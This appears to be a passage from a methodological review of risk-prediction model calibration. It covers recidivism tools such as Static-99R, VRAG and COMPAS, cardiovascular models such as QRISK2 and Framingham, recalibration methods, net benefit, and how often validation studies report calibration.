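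The widths of the intervals imply about 520 reoffenders in the Texas analysis and 23 in the Californian one. Chance therefore cannot explain the overestimation in Texas, but it could explain all of it in California. The men in the Californian sample were paroled in 2006 and 2007. According to the tool's manual, *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a later update added information on deaths and deportations. A man who has died or left the country can't be arrested in California, so counting him as not having reoffended makes the E/O ratio too high.

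The ratio also depends on which norms the analyst uses. The workbook has one table for routine samples and another for men whom authorities had already selected as high-risk. For a score of 2, the five-year norm is 4.6% in the routine table and 11.3% in the other. If 5 of 100 men with this score reoffend, E/O is 0.9 with the first table and 2.3 with the second. At a score of 8, the norms are proportionally much closer, at 31% and 36%. *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* likewise found consistent differences between the two kinds of sample only at low and moderate scores.

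Switching to the other table is not always enough. In *A preliminary analysis of sexual recidivism and predictive validity of the static-99r*, Azizian, Olver and colleagues (2022) studied men discharged from California's state hospitals after being held as "sexually violent predators". Both tables overestimated the men's reoffending. Azizian and colleagues suggest that the men's older age at release and long hospital stays may be responsible.

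In routine samples, calibration seems to fail mainly because the overall level of reoffending varies. Lee and Hanson pooled 12 such samples for the 2021 Static-99R norms. Palo Alto University's summary, *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R*, reports that the base rates (the intercepts on the log-odds scale) differed between samples by more than chance, but the increase in risk per point (the slope) did not.

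Differences in policing and record-keeping could produce this pattern, since some of the samples counted charges and others only convictions. The share of men who reoffended sexually was 6.7% within five years across the 12 samples. In Norway it was only 3.4% of 858 men after about six years, as Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues (2020) found in *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen for Risk of Sex Crime*. Rates were also below the norms among 4,433 men whom probation officers assessed in British Columbia, according to Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work?*

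In the British Columbia study's meta-analysis, the tool predicted better where officers had appropriate training. But careless scoring alone can't explain the Texas ratio, and a more likely explanation is that the rate of recorded reoffending was lower in Texas than in the norm samples. In the routine norms, each extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.44. Random scoring errors with a standard deviation of one point would raise the expected number of reoffenders by only about 7%, because errors upward add slightly more risk than errors downward remove.

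### Calibration within groups

A tool can be well calibrated for a whole population but not for a group within it. The original Static-99 overestimated the risk of older men, because most men in its development samples were well under 50 and offending declines with age. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) used data on 8,390 men from 24 samples to give age more weight in a revised version, the Static-99R. The new weights hardly improved how well the tool ranked men by risk, but they fitted older men's reoffending rates much better. Age can now change the score by up to four points. A young man with a total of 5 has a five-year norm of 12.8%, while an older man with the same record could have a total of 1 and a norm of 3.2%.

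Women are the other well-known example. US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). According to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) found that it predicted arrests well for both sexes but overestimated women's likelihood of reoffending. An overall E/O ratio can easily hide such an error, because most people under supervision are men. Suppose a tool predicts a 20% risk for each of 900 men and 100 women, and 189 of the men and 11 of the women reoffend. The overall ratio is 200/200, or 1.0, but the ratio for women is 20/11, or 1.8.

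Even a sample of 1,000 people would provide little evidence about the women. The confidence interval for their ratio is wide, from 1.0 to 3.3, because it is based on only 11 events. An analyst who wants to check calibration in a small group has to plan the sample around that group. If the analyst checks twenty groups, about one should be expected to look miscalibrated by chance.

### The COMPAS dispute

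COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended.

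Both sets of figures were correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, then proved that a tool generally can't satisfy both standards when base rates differ. The share of non-reoffenders whom a tool flags, f, depends on three other quantities:

f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here r is the group's base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If two groups have the same v but different r, then f and m can't both be the same across the groups, unless the tool never flags a non-reoffender.

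The conflict arises even when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. For example, a tool might give each person either a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and people in both groups might reoffend at exactly those rates. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people get the 60% prediction, and 400 of the 1,000 reoffend. In group B, 200 of 1,000 people get it, and 280 of the 1,000 reoffend. If a court treats 60% as high risk, it flags 200 of the 600 non-reoffenders in group A (33%), but only 80 of the 720 in group B (11%). It also misses 25% of the reoffenders in group A and 57% in group B.

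Supporters of equal error rates focus on people who would not have reoffended. Among them, Black people are more likely to be wrongly labeled high risk and perhaps jailed, and probabilities that are accurate on average do little to help them. Supporters also object to the outcome data. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, a tool calibrated for arrests will still overestimate how often Black people commit crimes.

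Supporters of calibration reply that a judge has to know what a score means. If a prediction of 60% meant 60% for one group and 45% for the other, the judge would have to take race into account to read it correctly. Equalizing error rates would require distorting the probabilities or using a different cutoff for each group, so a court would release some people and detain others at the same risk.

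The theorem doesn't establish which standard matters more, but it does imply that unequal error rates are not evidence of miscalibration and that calibration alone doesn't make a tool fair. For example, a tool that predicted each defendant's risk as the base rate of their racial group would be calibrated in each group, but few people would accept it. The objection about arrests is harder to answer, because no statistical adjustment can recover crimes missing from the records.

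### Four ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is to change the intercept. The analyst estimates one number from local data and adds it to everyone's log-odds. With 100 events among 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for this number is about ±0.2, so the odds are right to within roughly a fifth. This repair is enough if the miscalibration comes from a base-rate shift.

Changing both the intercept and the slope also corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling when they use it to turn a model's raw scores into probabilities. Yusufujiang and colleagues used a second regression of this kind to get probabilities from their support vector machine, but the probabilities were still miscalibrated because adjusting the intercept and slope can't correct every pattern of miscalibration.

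Neural networks often get a simpler correction, temperature scaling, which estimates only one number, T:

logit(new p) = logit(p) / T

Temperature scaling is the same as recalibration with a slope of 1/T and an intercept of zero. A T above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%, so the method can correct an overconfident classifier but not a risk tool that overestimates everyone's risk.

Isotonic regression estimates a calibration curve, assuming only that the curve never falls. The analyst sorts people by predicted risk and compares the event rates of neighboring groups. If the group with higher predictions has a lower event rate, the analyst merges the two groups and assigns them their joint rate, repeating this until the rates no longer fall as predicted risk rises. This flexibility requires more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the event and 200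 without it for a precise calibration curve.

The table below shows the probabilities these repairs give for the VRAG, the violence risk checklist from the Zurich study. It again leaves out the seven men with a norm of 100%.

| Norm | Men | Observed rate | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10 | 10% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 12% | 22 | 0% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
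| 17% | 41 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| 35% | 41 | 15% | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| 44% | 43 | 19% | 21% | 21% | 19% |
| 55% | 34 | 32% | 30% | 29% | 32% |
| 76% | 8 | 50% | 52% | 49% | 50% |

A new intercept produces almost all of the improvement in calibration, and a new slope adds almost nothing. Isotonic regression comes closest to the observed rates, but with only 34 reoffenders in the table, it partly fits noise. It merges the two lowest bins because the observed rate falls from one of 10 men in the first to none of 22 in the second.

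Full refitting re-estimates every coefficient. It is the only one of the four repairs that can correct the weight of a single predictor, such as family history, and the only one that can substantially improve the ranking. It needs about as much data as a new model. Yusufujiang and colleagues calculated a minimum of 266 patients, 48 of them with a clot, for a logistic regression with their six predictors, and weaker predictors would require more patients. The Innsbruck researchers had 4,888 patients, enough to refit, and calibration improved. Some improvement is automatic when the same patients are used to refit the model and to draw the new curve, so a repaired model needs to be tested on other people.

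### The case against automatic recalibration

Swaminathan and colleagues object to what they call reflexive recalibration, which means adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated, without asking why. They argue that this makes a bad result look good in print but may leave doctors with a worse model.

In one scenario, Hospital A develops a model to predict the recurrence of cancer after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it using data from its own patients. The model was miscalibrated there because pathologists at the two hospitals evaluate tumors differently, but Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method. Once it does, the original model will be well calibrated at Hospital B and the recalibrated one will be miscalibrated.

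Several teams have recalibrated the Framingham model of heart disease for ethnic groups whose risk it overestimated or underestimated, without discussing the cause of the errors. Giving one ethnic group a new intercept is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race, which many researchers reject unless there is a strong causal reason for it. Knowing the cause can also spare other hospitals from collecting new data. For example, the finding about family history applies wherever clinicians record only remarkable cases.

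The best reply is that patients need a prediction now, and the cause may never become clear, as in Innsbruck. Until Hospital B changes its method, the recalibrated model gives its patients better predictions. In another scenario, Hospital B's pathology is unusual and the recalibrated model does harm in most other places, but only if other hospitals adopt it. Labeling the model with the place and date of the recalibration would prevent much of that harm, and regular checks would show when the correction no longer worked. Swaminathan and colleagues accept part of this reply. They do not oppose recalibration itself, they acknowledge that data and expertise may be lacking, and they consider even a partial understanding of the cause useful. Van Calster and colleagues, whom they criticize, wrote only that updating "should be considered".

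The disagreement is therefore mostly about the order of the steps, which matters most when the outcomes are in doubt. If dropped charges are missing from the Swiss records, the new VRAG probabilities in the table are too low, and a parole board that used them would underestimate the men's risk. Treatment can mislead an analyst in the same way. If doctors give a preventive drug to everyone a model flags, and the drug works, fewer of those patients will have the event and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. If an analyst then lowered the predictions, the model would stop flagging patients whom the drug was protecting, and they would no longer get it.

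## What poor calibration does to decisions

Many decisions depend on whether a predicted risk crosses a threshold. Guidelines may recommend offering advanced surgery when the predicted risk of cancer is 10% or higher, and a parole board may refuse release when the predicted risk of violence is above a certain level. A miscalibrated model puts some people on the wrong side of the threshold, even if it ranks them well.

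### Thresholds and the harm of each error

Suppose treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and does harm H to one who doesn't. For a patient with risk p, treatment is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the threshold t, so

t / (1 − t) = H / B

At a threshold of 10%, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so a surgeon who chooses 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each true case. At 5% the limit is 19, and at 40% it is 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries considered anything from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model. At the extremes, they disagreed about the relative harm of needless surgery by a factor of almost 13.

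The threshold should therefore depend on the consequences of the decision. Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity (the share of people with the event whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model does not flag) in their data. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats missed events and false alarms as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

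A threshold works as intended only if the predicted probabilities near it are right. If a model doubles every risk, a surgeon who applies a 10% threshold is using a true threshold of 5%. Among patients right at that threshold, the surgeon accepts 19 false alarms per cancer instead of nine.

### QRISK2 and Framingham

*Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) compared two models using the records of 2 million patients from 364 general practices. One model, QRISK2-2011, was based on British patients. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, had adapted the other from an American equation, Framingham. The usual threshold for preventive treatment was then a 10-year risk of 20%.

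Among men aged 35 to 74, QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and Framingham 0.750. QRISK2 was well calibrated except in the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, whereas Framingham overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at all ages. For every 1,000 men, the results were:

| Model and threshold | Men flagged | Men flagged who had an event |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, 20% | 110 | 18 |
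| QRISK2, 15% | 191 | 27 |
| Framingham, 20% | 206 | 27 |

At the 20% threshold, Framingham flagged 96 more men than QRISK2, but only nine of them had an event during follow-up. Most of the difference was due to calibration. When its threshold was lowered to 15%, QRISK2 flagged as many men who had events as Framingham did at 20%, and only 15 fewer men overall. Framingham's poorer ranking therefore accounts for 15 of the 96 extra men, and its inflated probabilities account for the other 81.

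This study shows that two models with AUCs only 0.02 apart can differ almost twofold in how many men they select for treatment. QRISK2 ranked patients better than Framingham in both sexes. *Calibration*, by Van Calster and colleagues, nevertheless uses the study as an example of a badly calibrated model with a higher AUC than its well-calibrated competitor, 0.776 against 0.771. The 0.776 is Framingham's AUC in women, for whom Collins and Altman report 0.802 for QRISK2.

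The comparison favored QRISK2 somewhat, because its developers had used similar British records. Cholesterol values were also missing for 78% of the patients, so the researchers had to estimate them statistically.

*Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* reports that QRISK2 did less well in a west London cohort, underestimating risk in both South Asian and European patients. At the 20% threshold, the people QRISK2 flagged accounted for only 42% of the cardiovascular events over ten years. Framingham flagged 50% more people, and those it flagged accounted for 54% of the events. Poor calibration leads to undertreatment or overtreatment, depending on whether the model underestimates or overestimates risk.

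Newer models have similar problems. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) tested QRISK3, the European SCORE2 and the American PREVENT in UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. The models had similar AUCs (0.68 to 0.75) and overestimated risk, particularly in older people. Part of the reason may be that the volunteers are healthier than the general population.

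The British threshold for high risk has fallen from 20% to 10%, according to *Treatment and control of low-density lipoprotein for primary prevention*. In Collins and Altman's data, this change would raise the number of men flagged by QRISK2 from 110 to 309 per 1,000. But that increase results from a deliberate decision to accept nine false alarms per true case instead of four, whereas nobody had decided to accept the extra false alarms from Framingham.

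### Net benefit

Net benefit measures the value of a model's decisions at a given threshold:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (people the model flags who have the event), FP is the number of false positives (people it flags who don't), and n is the number of people assessed. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. A model is useful only if it does better than both flagging nobody and flagging everyone.

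The VRAG data from Zurich can serve as an example, with an illustrative threshold of 30%. The published norms reach 30% in bins 5 to 9, which contain 133 men. Of these, 32 reoffended and 101 did not:

32/206 − (101/206) × 0.3/0.7 = 0.155 − 0.210 = −0.055

A parole board with this threshold would have done better to flag nobody. If it had known the observed rates, it would have flagged only bins 7 to 9, with 49 men, of whom 18 reoffended:

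18/206 − (31/206) × 0.3/0.7 = 0.087 − 0.064 = +0.023

This is as useful as identifying 23 reoffenders per 1,000 men with no false alarms. The tool ranks the men the same way in both calculations, and only the cutoff changes, from a VRAG score of 0 to a score of 14.

The second figure is optimistic because the observed rates come from the same 206 men. Bin 7's rate of 32% barely reaches the threshold, and its credible interval is 19% to 49%. Without that bin, the board would flag 15 men, seven of whom reoffended, for a net benefit of +0.017. The negative result for the norms is also uncertain. The reoffending rate among the 133 men was 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 32%, and a true rate above 30% would make the net benefit positive.

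*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that a model is better than flagging nobody exactly when the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold, and better than flagging everyone exactly when the event rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. With a 10% threshold, 20 of the 316 women ADNEX did not flag (6%) had a malignant tumor. That is below the threshold, so the model was slightly better than advanced surgery for everyone, with a net benefit of 0.44 against 0.43, even though it underestimated risk.

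A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because people weigh the two errors differently. Three points on the VRAG's curve are:

| Threshold | Men flagged by norms | Net benefit of norms | Men flagged by observed rates | Net benefit of observed rates | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 133 | +0.033 | 49 | +0.050 | −0.025 |
| 30% | 133 | −0.055 | 49 | +0.023 | −0.172 |
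| 40% | 92 | −0.087 | 15 | +0.008 | −0.367 |

The norms do harm at every threshold above 24%, so whether they would have harmed decisions in Zurich depends on how a board weighs detaining a man who would not have reoffended against releasing one who would. Net benefit cannot settle that moral question, and Hoessly warns that the measure becomes arbitrary when the threshold is not based on real harms and benefits.

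Collins and Altman found that, at the 20% threshold, QRISK2's net benefit over Framingham was equivalent to identifying five more cases per 1,000 men with no additional unnecessary treatment. Framingham was no better than treating nobody. Half of the patients had less than six years of follow-up, so the event counts in the earlier table can't go directly into the net benefit formula. Collins and Altman used a version that allows for incomplete follow-up.

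### When miscalibration does harm

Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied the effect of miscalibration in simulations of 500,000 patients each. They started with correct probabilities and then shifted or stretched them without changing their order. Every kind of miscalibration reduced net benefit, but only some kinds made a model worse than having no model:

- Overestimation could make a model worse than treating nobody, at thresholds above the base rate. The VRAG norms fit this pattern, since the base rate in Zurich was 18%.
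- Underestimation could make it worse than treating everyone, at thresholds below the base rate.
- Predictions that were too extreme could do both.
- Predictions that were too close to the average never made the model worse than either default.

The damage was smaller when the model discriminated well or the threshold was close to the base rate.

Van Calster and Vickers also give a real example. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the abdomen, an operation that has no benefit if the nodes contain only benign tissue. A model built on 150 Norwegian patients predicted the probability of benign tissue. Among 315 patients in Indiana, its AUC was 0.77, but its calibration slope was only 0.53. A surgeon would presumably want to be fairly sure the tissue was benign before skipping the operation. Yet at thresholds between 65% and 90%, following the model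 was worse than operating on everyone. Recalibration removed the harm, although the researchers tested it on the same patients.

A model can beat both defaults and still lead to worse decisions than it would if it were recalibrated. At a 20% threshold, the VRAG norms had a positive net benefit, but the observed rates had a higher one. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues therefore call miscalibration harmful whenever correcting it would substantially increase net benefit (*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*).

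A tool can also have a positive net benefit for the whole population while harming a group within it. The tool in the earlier example predicted a 20% risk for everyone, but only 11% of the women reoffended. With a threshold of 15%, it would flag all the women, although their actual risk is too low to justify flagging them.

### Uses that need only a ranking

Some decisions depend only on the order of the predictions. If a treatment program in Zurich had 49 places and gave them to the men with the highest VRAG scores, it would select the men in bins 7 to 9 whatever the norms were. Of those men, 37% reoffended, compared with 12% of the others. Rossegger and colleagues ask what practical use the differences between bins have if the norms are unreliable, and one use is filling a fixed number of places.

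But the ranking does not show how many places are worth filling. If the program expanded to 133 places, the additional 84 men would come from bins 5 and 6, where 17% reoffended. Whether treating them is worthwhile depends on that rate, which the norms of 35% and 44% overstate. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, address the opposite problem, in which a model flags more people than there are places for. They calculate the "realized" net benefit that remains under that limit.

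Miscalibration can also distort the ranking when it differs between groups. If a tool overestimates women's risk, some women will get places that should go to men at higher risk. Ranking people only within their own group avoids this, but someone must then decide how many places each group gets. *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease* tested a strategy that also used the 90th centile of predicted risk to identify younger people. The strategy flagged about 150% more women up to age 53 and men up to age 47 than the comparison strategy, but a person's centile does not show whether their risk is high enough to justify treatment.

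A hospital can also manage without accurate probabilities if it validates a cutoff in its own patients. Van Calster and colleagues searched the ADNEX data for the cutoff with the least total harm, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The best cutoff was a predicted risk of 6%, although it would have been 10% for a calibrated model. A hospital with similar patients could use 6% without correcting the model.

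A cutoff that works in one clinic may fail in another with a different base rate. At the usual 10% cutoff, the ADNEX model flagged 95% of malignant tumors and 36% of benign ones. If those shares stayed the same in a clinic where only 1% of tumors were malignant, there would be about 37 false alarms for every cancer detected, far more than the nine that a 10% cutoff allows. Researchers who validate a cutoff therefore need to know the event rate among the people above it, and comparing that rate with the cutoff is already a limited check of calibration.

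These uses can excuse a study from drawing a full calibration curve, but only if nobody relies on the probabilities. That condition is hard to meet when a tool publishes a percentage for every score. Rossegger and colleagues regard these percentages as such tools' main advantage over structured professional judgment, but warn that overestimates may lead to long sentences, costly compulsory therapy or unnecessary supervision. In medicine, a couple considering IVF may use the predicted chance of a live birth to decide whether treatment is worth the strain. They have their own threshold, which researchers cannot validate in advance, and an inflated percentage would give them false hope.

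A percentage can mislead a court even without a formal threshold. If an evaluator quotes the VRAG norm of 55% for a man in bin 7, a judge will conclude that he is more likely than not to commit another violent offense, although about one in three such men in Zurich did.

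## How often validation studies report calibration

The main evidence on how often researchers report calibration comes from systematic reviews. Reviewers search databases with fixed terms, keep every study that meets their criteria, and record the same items from each, such as whether it gives an AUC or a calibration plot. The share of studies with a calibration result ranges from 2% in one review to 85% in another. This is partly because reporting differs between fields, and partly because reviewers included different kinds of studies and counted different things as calibration.

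External validations are the most informative studies to count, because good calibration in the development data is weak evidence of good calibration in new people. Several reviews nevertheless combine development and validation studies in a single percentage.

### External validations in medicine

Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, reviewed how researchers conduct and report external validations. They believed theirs was the first systematic review of the subject. They searched for articles from 2010 in 119 core clinical journals, including all the major medical journals. To qualify, an article had to test a model on people from another place or period, so a random split of one dataset was not enough. Of 11,826 articles, 78 qualified, and these tested 120 models. In 33 of the 78, the researchers had also developed the model.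 The other 45 articles tested published models, but 18 of these articles shared at least one author with the development paper.

Fifty-three of the 78 articles (68%, confidence interval 56% to 78%) reported no assessment of calibration. Eleven (14%) showed a calibration plot, and 15 or 16 reported a Hosmer–Lemeshow test (the paper gives both numbers). By comparison, 57 (73%) reported an AUC.

Twenty-one articles did not report discrimination, and 16 did not state the number of events. Even if all 21 also omitted calibration, another 32 reported discrimination without it. Collins and colleagues accept that a study of clinical usefulness may not need a separate calibration result, because miscalibration often shows up in a decision curve, but only one of the 78 articles assessed clinical usefulness.

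Many of these studies could have measured calibration only roughly. The median number of events was 106, which would give an E/O ratio of 1 a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.21. This is precise enough to detect an error as large as the VRAG's in Zurich, but not an overestimate of 10%.

Later reviews of narrower medical fields found similar or somewhat higher shares. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) found 28 external validations of models that predict how patients with depression, anxiety or psychosis will respond to treatment. Eleven reported both calibration and discrimination, 16 reported only discrimination, and one reported neither. The true share reporting calibration may be slightly lower than 11 in 28, because the reviewers excluded studies that had not evaluated their model in any recommended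 way.

Even models that hospitals use often lack a calibration result from an external validation. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) identified 56 models that had reached clinical practice, in articles published from 2010 to the start of 2024. Researchers had externally validated only 15 of these models and had checked calibration for six, or 11% of the 56, each time with a plot. Eleven of 38 later assessments of a model's impact in practice also included calibration.

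When a field has few validation studies, the share reporting calibration depends heavily on whether one counts models, studies or people. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults* (Ho, Pugh and colleagues, 2024) found a calibration result for one of nine externally validated models, or 11%. The nine models came from five studies, so the share of studies was 20%. One study of 193 people tested five of the models and reported calibration for none. The study that reported calibration covered 5.3 million hospital patients, more than 99% of the people in the review.

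Most external validations of cardiovascular models in people with HIV do report calibration. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk among people living with HIV*, reviewed 13 such validations, some of which also developed new models. Nine reported calibration and discrimination, one reported only calibration, two only discrimination and one neither. Many of these researchers wanted to know whether models built for the general population underestimate risk in people with HIV, which is a question about calibration. One of the two studies that reported only discrimination had eight cardiovascular events among 808 people. The confidence interval for its E/O ratio would have stretched from half the estimate to twice it, so readers would have learned little from the ratio.

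### Tools for predicting crime and violence

Calibration results are much scarcer for tools that predict reoffending. Fazel and colleagues identified 11 tools that courts commonly use at sentencing. They searched three databases and Google Scholar for validation studies up to February 2021 that had followed adult offenders and recorded new offenses, and contacted researchers when information was missing. They found 36 studies with 597,665 participants in seven countries. Two of the 11 tools had no eligible study, and only the developers had tested two others.

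Two of the 36 studies (6%) reported calibration, both for the Static-99. Fazel and colleagues list a co-author of each study among the developers of the revised tool, so neither team was completely independent. Most of the 36 studies reported only an AUC. In the 16 independent studies with more than 500 participants, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Fazel and colleagues recorded either an E/O ratio or a Brier score as a measure of calibration. This definition is generous because the Brier score also depends on discrimination, but it may also be too narrow because it would exclude a study that showed only a calibration plot. Even so, a few overlooked plots would not change the conclusion that most of these studies did not report calibration.

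A second review found even fewer calibration results. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. The studies tested 36 tools, and 47 of the studies included an external validation. Forty-one studies reported only the AUC. One study reported calibration, for the FoVOx tool.

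Some of the tools in these two reviews do not produce probabilities, so their calibration cannot be measured. But the VRAG does have published probabilities, and none of the eight VRAG studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported calibration.

The reviews are not fully independent of each other. Seena Fazel led the first and was the senior author of the second, and tools such as the Static-99 appear in both. They also do not cover all the research on calibration in criminal justice. The first does not include the Zurich study because the VRAG is not one of the 11 sentencing tools, and the second does not include it because the study's participants were offenders supervised by the justice system. Researchers in this field do sometimes measure calibration, but most of these 86 studies do not report a result for it.

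### Reviews that include development studies

External validations make up a small part of the literature on prediction. Bouwmeester, Zuithoff and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, searched every 2008 issue of six leading general medical journals and found 71 studies that used several variables to predict an outcome. Only three were pure external validations, and another three developed a model and validated it externally. Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023), in *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, found 118 studies from July 2020 that developed a logistic regression model, 19 of which included an external validation. A review that includes every kind of prediction study will therefore mostly describe how researchers report on development data.

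Stroke research is the most favorable example. Fahey, Crayton and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality and functional outcome following ischemic stroke*, reviewed 109 articles about models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and 93 of them (85%) reported a calibration result. But the reviewers included only validation studies with at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not, and development studies with at least ten events per variable considered. About half of the datasets in the 2010 review had fewer than 100 events and would have failed the requirement for validation studies. Researchers with large samples may be more likely to report calibration, so the 85% probably does not apply to stroke studies in general.

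Two reviews from October 2026 cover artificial intelligence models, mostly machine learning. One of them, *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026), examined 45 studies of models for sepsis, wound infections and related complications after abdominal surgery. Nine studies (20%) explicitly analyzed calibration. Forty-four had developed a model, and only 15 tested their main model on patients from a later period or another center, or had an independent team test it.

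Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, found a calibration assessment in 12 of 169 studies (7%), compared with an AUC in 82 and plain accuracy in 127. In 122 of the studies, the model detected kidney disease that was already present rather than predicting a future event, and 60 studies used the same public dataset of 400 cases. Only 21 had an external validation, and the share of those that assessed calibration could be anywhere from 0% to 57%, depending on how many of the 12 were among them. The 7% is good evidence about research on kidney disease classifiers, but not about how often validation studies report calibration.

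The table lists the external validations first and the mixed or development studies after them.

| Review | Field | Publication years | What was counted | With calibration | With discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Medicine, 119 core journals | 2010 | 78 external validation articles | 25 (32%) | 57 (73%) |
| Burghoorn and colleagues | Outcomes of psychiatric treatment | To November 2021 | 28 external validation studies | 11 (39%) | 27 (96%) |
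| Saelmans and colleagues | Models in clinical use | 2010 to January 2024 | 15 externally validated models | 6 (40%) | No count |
| Ho and colleagues | Care-home admission | 2005 to 2023 | 9 externally validated models | 1 (11%) | 7 (78%) with an AUC |
| Yu and colleagues | Cardiovascular disease in people with HIV | 2010 to 2021 | 13 external validation studies | 10 (77%) | 11 (85%) |
| Fazel and colleagues | Reoffending, sentencing tools | To February 2021 | 36 validation studies | 2 (6%) | Most |
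| Ogonah and colleagues | Violence after psychiatric discharge | To November 2022 | 50 studies, 47 with external validation | 1 (2%) | At least 41 (82%) |
| Saelmans and colleagues | Models in clinical use | 2010 to January 2024 | 56 models at development | 18 (32%) | 52 (93%) |
| Fahey and colleagues | Death or disability after stroke | To September 2015 | 109 development and validation articles | 93 (85%) | At least 71 (65%) |
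| Alghoul and colleagues | AI for complications after surgery | 2014 to 2026 | 45 studies, 44 with development | 9 (20%) | No count |
| Suleiman and colleagues | AI for kidney disease | 2021 to 2026 | 169 studies, 21 with external validation | 12 (7%) | 82 (49%) with an AUC |

### Where "rarely" is accurate

Validation studies rarely report calibration for tools that predict crime and violence, where the shares are 6% and 2%. "Rarely" is too strong for medicine as a whole. Collins and colleagues wrote that calibration is "inexplicably rarely reported", but about a third of the articles they reviewed reported some assessment of it. The share was about two in five among the psychiatric models and the models in clinical use. It is more accurate to say that a minority of external validations in these areas report calibration. It is wrong to say that calibration is rarely reported for cardiovascular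 models in people with HIV.

The small reviews give imprecise estimates. The figure for models in clinical use, six out of 15, is compatible with a long-run share between 16% and 68%, so it doesn't show that these models are better documented than others.

"Rarely" describes medical studies more accurately if only a calibration plot counts as reporting calibration. Of the 2010 articles, 14% had one. Burghoorn and colleagues found plots in three of 28 studies, and Yu and colleagues in three of 13. Plots were more common in the stroke articles (55 of 109) and in the external validations of models in clinical use (six of 15).

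### Results that are only a p-value

Many of the studies in the "with calibration" column report little more than a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose p-value does not show the size or direction of an error. In the 2010 review, 25 articles assessed calibration and 11 had a plot. The other 14 probably relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test alone, because the test and the plot are the only methods that Collins and colleagues list.

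The same calculation for the stroke articles gives 38 of 93. Of the 55 articles with plots, 20 did not report a calibration slope or a confidence interval.

The psychiatric and HIV studies relied less on significance tests. Of the 11 psychiatric studies with a calibration result, four gave a slope, three a plot, one an intercept and three a Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Yu and colleagues list the methods for nine of the ten HIV studies that reported calibration. Six gave an observed-to-expected ratio, a plot or both. The other three gave only a significance test or, in one case, a significance test and a Brier score. Two used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, and the third used the Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino test, a similar test for studies with incomplete follow-up.

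### Whether reporting has improved

Arranging these percentages by date would not show a reliable trend, because the differences between fields are far larger than any plausible change within a year. Three of the reviews ended their searches within 12 months of each other, in November 2021, January 2022 and November 2022, and their shares were 39%, 77% and 2%. The date of a search is also a poor guide to the age of the studies. The stroke review's percentage, for example, is an average over 35 years of research.

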